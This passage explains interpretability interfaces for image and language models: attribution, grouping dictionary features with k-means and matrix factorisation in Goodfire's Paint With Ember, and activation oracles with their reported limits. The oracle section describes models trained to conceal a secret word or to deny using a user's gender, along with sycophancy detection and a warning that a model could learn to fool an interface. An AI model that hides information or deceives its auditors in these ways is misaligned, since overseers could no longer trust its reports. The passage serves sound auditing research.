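The problems with dictionaries are different, because none of the experiments shows that a stable and complete dictionary is impossible. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the true features equally common in their artificial data, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from many training runs and started new dictionaries from those most likely to recur. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. Like the dictionaries of Fel and colleagues, they had a chosen starting point, but the features chosen had already recurred in runs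 with different seeds.

Better training can only recover a unique set of features if the model has one. If a model uses a whole plane of directions and no axis within it is special, two dictionaries can divide the plane differently without either being wrong. A picture of the whole plane might then be more faithful than separate icons for two arbitrary directions.

How hard it is to map the connections between features depends on how many of them matter. A model could in principle respond differently to every combination of its features, and no interface could list 2^10,240 combinations. But a trained model might depend mostly on far fewer interactions, which researchers could hope to map. None of the studies of image models described here has measured how many such interactions there are.

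## Interfaces that combine several views

People usually open a model's feature dictionary to solve a particular problem, such as finding out why an image generator keeps drawing a branch under every robin. They need to know which inputs activate the robin feature, what the feature changes in the output, where in the image it is active, which other features it works with and what is missing from the dictionary. Answering each of these questions requires a different view.

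| Question | View that helps most | What the view leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What activates the feature? | Strongly and weakly activating images | Properties that always occur together in the dataset |
| What does it do? | An icon, or one image with and without steering | Effects in contexts nobody has tried |
| Where is it active? | A map of its activation over the patches | Whether the activation there affects the output |
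| Which features does it work with? | Groups of features, or links between layers | Combinations that are absent from the chosen images |
| What is missing? | The output with and without the residual | What the residual represents |

### Pictures and attribution

In 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* argued that researchers were developing such views separately and should combine them. In one example, Inception v1 classifies a photograph of a Labrador retriever. A picture of a neuron can show that the network has a detector for floppy ears, but not whether this detector affected the label. The article addresses this with attribution, which estimates how much each activation contributed to an output. Attribution multiplies the activation by the output's sensitivity to it, much like the score that Gu and colleagues use to rank patch features. In the article's interface, a user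 can hover over a channel to see where in the photograph it is active and which labels it supports. Clicking on the channel shows which channels in earlier layers contributed most to it.

This calculation assumes that the output changes linearly with the inputs. In the model where car = max(0, wheels + windows − 1), when wheels and windows are both 1, the car feature is also 1, and raising either input raises it at a rate of 1. Each input therefore gets an attribution of 1, so they add up to twice the actual activation. Turning the inputs on one at a time doesn't help, because whichever comes second gets all the credit. *Building Blocks* acknowledges this problem but says it should be small between neighbouring layers, where the mapping is almost linear. For layers further apart, it relies on its authors' experience that attribution between high-level features is fairly consistent.

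### Why an interface has to leave things out

One layer of Inception v1 can have tens of thousands of neurons, far too many for a person to inspect for each photograph. Summing each channel's attributions over all positions leaves only a few hundred numbers, but positive and negative attributions can cancel. If a channel that detects ears contributes +2 on a dog's head and −2 on a cushion, its total is zero, and the user may conclude that it played no part.

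*Building Blocks* therefore argues that interfaces should be "human scale" as well as meaningful. It proposes calculating a small number of groups for each image, made from neurons and positions that tend to be active together. The designer has to decide what the groups should preserve. Groups that reproduce the activations show what the network detected, groups that reproduce the attributions show what caused the current output, and groups that reproduce the output's sensitivity to each activation show what would change the output. All three lose some information, and a group that describes one image well may be useless for another.

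### Grouping features by direction

Daujotas had the same problem with CLIP. His dictionary often had several active features for one subject, such as a cat, and he found that each added some visual detail. A sparser dictionary would have used fewer and more general features, but at the cost of a larger residual. He kept the detailed dictionary and grouped its active features with k-means, a standard method that sorts points into k clusters:

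1. Scale the decoder vector of every active feature to length 1.
2. For several values of k, sort the vectors into k groups with similar directions, giving more weight to features with higher activations.
3. Add up the activations in each group to get its activation mass.
4. Keep the largest k for which every group reaches a minimum mass.

Suppose an image has three cat features with activations of 12, 6 and 5, two plant features with 8 and 4, and a border feature with 2. Each group must have a mass of at least 10. With two groups, the cat features have a mass of 23 and the rest have 14, so both pass. If the border feature is alone in its group whenever there are three or more groups, that group's mass of 2 is too small, and the method chooses two groups. The user then sees a cat group and a plant group, and the border feature is included in the plant group instead of being shown separately.

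This rule treats activation mass as a measure of importance. In support, Daujotas reports that lowering a fog feature thins the fog and lowering an animal's features shrinks the animal until it disappears. These observations compare a feature with itself at different strengths, so they don't show that a feature with an activation of 6 matters more than another with an activation of 2.

### Grouping features by where they occur

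CLIP's summary vector has no positions, so Daujotas could group features only by direction. In Paint With Ember, its drawing tool for SDXL Turbo, Goodfire also uses location. It arranges an image's feature activations in a table X with 256 rows, one per patch, and 10,240 columns, one per feature. It then applies non-negative matrix factorisation, which looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to X:

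X ≈ SB, with no negative entries in S or B

Each row of B is a factor, a weighted blend of features. Each row of S lists how strongly every factor is present in one patch. For a tiny image with four patches and three features, X might be:

| Patch | Eyes | Fur | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Two factors reproduce this table exactly. The head factor is (1, 2, 0) and the grass factor is (0, 0, 3). Their strengths are (2, 0) in patch 1, (1, 0) in patch 2, (0, 1) in patch 3 and (1, 1) in patch 4. For patch 4, this gives 1 × (1, 2, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 3) = (1, 2, 3).

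Users of Paint With Ember edit these two smaller tables. Painting the head onto patch 3 changes the patch's strengths from (0, 1) to (1, 1), which adds eyes and fur to the grass. Dragging moves strengths from some patches to others. Users can also change the blend, for example from (1, 2, 0) to (2, 2, 0), which strengthens the eyes wherever the head appears. Goodfire demonstrates this kind of edit by making a boat less like a sailboat and more like a ship with large sails.

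Goodfire found that three to eight factors usually divide an image most intuitively. With three factors, a picture of a horse separated into background trees, a galloping horse and a grassy field. An AI model supplied these names, so even the labels users see are interpretations.

The "cat head" factor shows why a group of features can be more useful than its strongest member. Goodfire's dictionary has no single feature that fully represents a cat's head, but it has at least nine narrower ones, for things such as cat eyes, close-ups of cat faces and the fur around a face. Painting with the blend produced a cat's head, while painting with only its strongest feature produced a different creature. An interface that described this region by the icon of its top feature would have misled the user. This is a single example, and Goodfire doesn't report how many of the other features the blend needs,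 which could be tested by removing them one at a time.

### What grouping hides

In the tiny example, the head patches all have twice as much fur as eyes. Suppose patch 2 is instead a close-up of an eye, with activations (2, 1, 0). If the head factor stays at (1, 2, 0), the best strength for this patch is 0.8, which gives (0.8, 1.6, 0). The interface would show less than half the eye activation and too much fur. Refitting the factors could spread the error over several patches, but no two factors would reproduce the table exactly.

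Factorisation can also merge features that the dictionary has separated. If a bird and a branch share the same patches of an image, putting both features into one factor reproduces those patches well. A user who paints with that factor gets both, even if the dictionary has a branch feature that draws no bird. K-means avoids this error because it ignores where features occur, but for the same reason it may keep a cat's eyes and fur apart.

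Both methods group features by activation, so the groups describe what is present in the image rather than what affects the output. *Building Blocks* had already offered factorising attributions as an alternative. Goodfire recovers some of the detail lost in grouping by letting users open a factor and adjust the features inside it. That may be enough for someone making a picture, who can see at once whether an edit worked, but someone auditing a model can't check the features hidden in a group this way.

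### Asking questions about activations in words

Instead of browsing features, a user could ask a language model what another model's activations contain. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced this task in *LatentQA* and trained a language model to perform it, using examples that pair activations with questions and answers. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the activations come from a model processing a prompt designed to give it some trait, and another language model writes the prompt, the question and the answer.

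Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training. Besides questions about such prompts, they used yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the model predicts the words before or after the activations it receives. They call the resulting models activation oracles. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it will study. Its prompt contains placeholders, and at each placeholder the researchers add an activation vector v to the oracle's own vector h:

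h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

If h = (3, 4), its length is 5, so v = (0, 20) is rescaled to 5 × (0, 1) before it is added, which gives (3, 9). Using v = (0, 2) gives the same result. The oracle therefore receives the direction of v but not its length. This lets it handle vectors from different layers, and even the decoder vector of a single feature, without new settings. However, Karvonen and colleagues got mixed results when they added explanations of such features to the training.

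They tested the oracles, which anyone can use by typing a question, on models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. Some of these models gave hints about a word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Another model had learned to act on a user's gender while denying any knowledge of it. The oracle outperformed the best earlier such method here too, which used sparse autoencoder features. The oracles matched or beat every competing method on three of four tasks, without the separate tuning that many of those methods needed.

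Karvonen and colleagues also describe what a user loses by using an oracle instead of features. A feature is a component that a researcher can strengthen, remove and trace through the model. An oracle returns an answer without showing how it was produced, often makes incorrect guesses, and is not trained to express uncertainty.

### When an oracle reads the text instead of the model

A correct answer doesn't prove that an oracle used anything deeper in the activations than the text. Much of its training consists of recovering nearby words, so it may reconstruct the text and answer from that. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested this with complete and incomplete versions of mathematics problems. They collected 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", and ran each one after both versions of its problem. The model's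 internal state should have differed between versions even though the fragment was identical. The oracle gave both versions the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing information.

In another test, they asked the oracle to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it. The numbers 10 and 12 came up for every problem, including those with answers of 138 and −8,369. They also judged 49.4% of responses to a varied set of reasoning problems to be vague or generic. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* adds that an oracle can answer from its own general knowledge, and recommends always repeating tests without the activations.

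The oracles did succeed at one task that resembles feature steering. When Jakkli and colleagues pushed a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, an oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's text.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, agreed with much of the criticism and improved the training in response. Their largest gain came from training on new questions about a model's later reasoning, chosen to be hard to answer from the earlier text alone. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

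They dispute the finding that oracles can barely detect sycophancy, which is when a model changes its answer to please the user. On their version of the task, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "No". But its probability of answering "Yes" was usually higher for the sycophantic cases. Its AUC, the chance that a random sycophantic case gets a higher score than a random ordinary one, was 0.83, compared with 0.5 for pure guessing. The objection doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUC, which was only 0.60 on their task.

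Asking the same question repeatedly can filter out many invented answers. In the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues took ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained.

Agreement can't reveal what an oracle consistently misses. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can put it into words. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* reports that an oracle built from a model with an unwanted quirk rarely identifies that quirk. An oracle's stated confidence can't be relied on to flag these failures either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that, inside steered oracles,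 the direction for written confidence is almost unrelated to the direction for being correct.

### An oracle for an image generator

All these oracles interpret language models. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, built one for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A small network condenses the activation vectors of all the image patches into 64 vectors, and a language model with 8 billion parameters receives these along with the question. They trained the oracle on about 2.5 million questions and answers about finished images, using activations from partway through generation.

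Some questions concern details that the prompt left open. Given only "capital letter a", for example, the generator has to choose a colour, and the oracle has to identify it. At steps 6, 13 and 21 of a 28-step process, the oracle answered more accurately than a larger model that was given the picture decoded at the same step. Its accuracy was low without activations or with activations from the wrong image. None of these comparisons gave a model the prompt, so part of the oracle's success could come from recovering the prompt and guessing the rest. But guessing wouldn't explain why its answers about unspecified details generally improved as generation went on.

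The oracle can also help to change the image. Because every step from the generator to the answer is differentiable, Yamamoto and colleagues could train a small set of additional weights to make the oracle answer "Pencil" instead of "Photography". *Building Blocks* warned that optimising a model through an interpretability interface might teach it to fool the interface. A separate AI model judged the finished images, which guards against that. With the strictest limit on how much the image could change, the method produced the wanted property in 40.6% of images, against 16.8% for Concept Sliders, an existing steering method. With the loosest limit, the gap was smaller, at 81.2% against 75.8%.

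They also used attribution to trace the oracle's answers back to 1,375 components of the generator. When they replaced the outputs of the four highest-scoring components with those from another image, such as a watercolour instead of an oil painting, the result took on the other image's property 56.2% of the time, compared with 7.5% for four random components. Tracing an answer in this way can therefore suggest which parts of the model to test.

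The evidence comes from one generator, one training run for each of the three steps, and AI judges whose ratings no one has checked against people's. When the oracle answers wrongly, it is unclear whether the information is absent or the oracle failed to read it. Yamamoto and colleagues didn't compare their oracle with a sparse autoencoder, so it is also unclear which approach would be more informative for someone using an image generator.

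Words alone can also miss differences between image features. *Building Blocks* points out that Inception v1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which respond to ears of slightly different droop and length. A user who reads "floppy ears" for each of them won't see how they differ, while pictures may show it. An oracle is better suited to broad questions, especially when the user doesn't know which features to look for, and the user can then test its answer by steering.

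### Claims about every architecture

Goodfire claims that its techniques "scale nicely to any neural network architecture". It has some evidence beyond images, from its own work on a reasoning model and on Evo 2, a model of genomes. Goodfire also offers a programming interface for two Llama language models, with features as its "core interface". In one demonstration, a simple classifier using only three features judged the sentiment of financial texts with 75% accuracy.

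These examples show that researchers can train dictionaries on different kinds of networks and find uses for them, but not that an interface like Paint With Ember would work equally well elsewhere. Painting relies on a 16 by 16 grid that matches positions in the picture and a block that determines the composition. Even among image generators, features in FLUX depended more on the prompt and were harder to steer. People can judge images quickly and without special knowledge, as Goodfire notes, but a user who painted part of a genome or a molecule would need an expert or an experiment to find out what had changed. Goodfire presents those uses as something to imagine, and for now the claim about any architecture is a prediction.

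The evidence suggests that no single interface is enough, although none of these researchers states this outright. *Building Blocks* comes closest, with its remark that current techniques "force us to show only specific aspects" of a model's behaviour. Bauer and colleagues say only that oracles "aren't the best tool in all circumstances". The branch under the robin illustrates the problem. An oracle might report that the model expects a branch, but that could be a guess based on the word "robin". A factor might contain both the bird and the branch only because they share patches. To find out whether the robin feature itself adds the branch, the user has to strengthen that feature in a picture of a lawn, and the result still won't show which photographs normally activate the feature.
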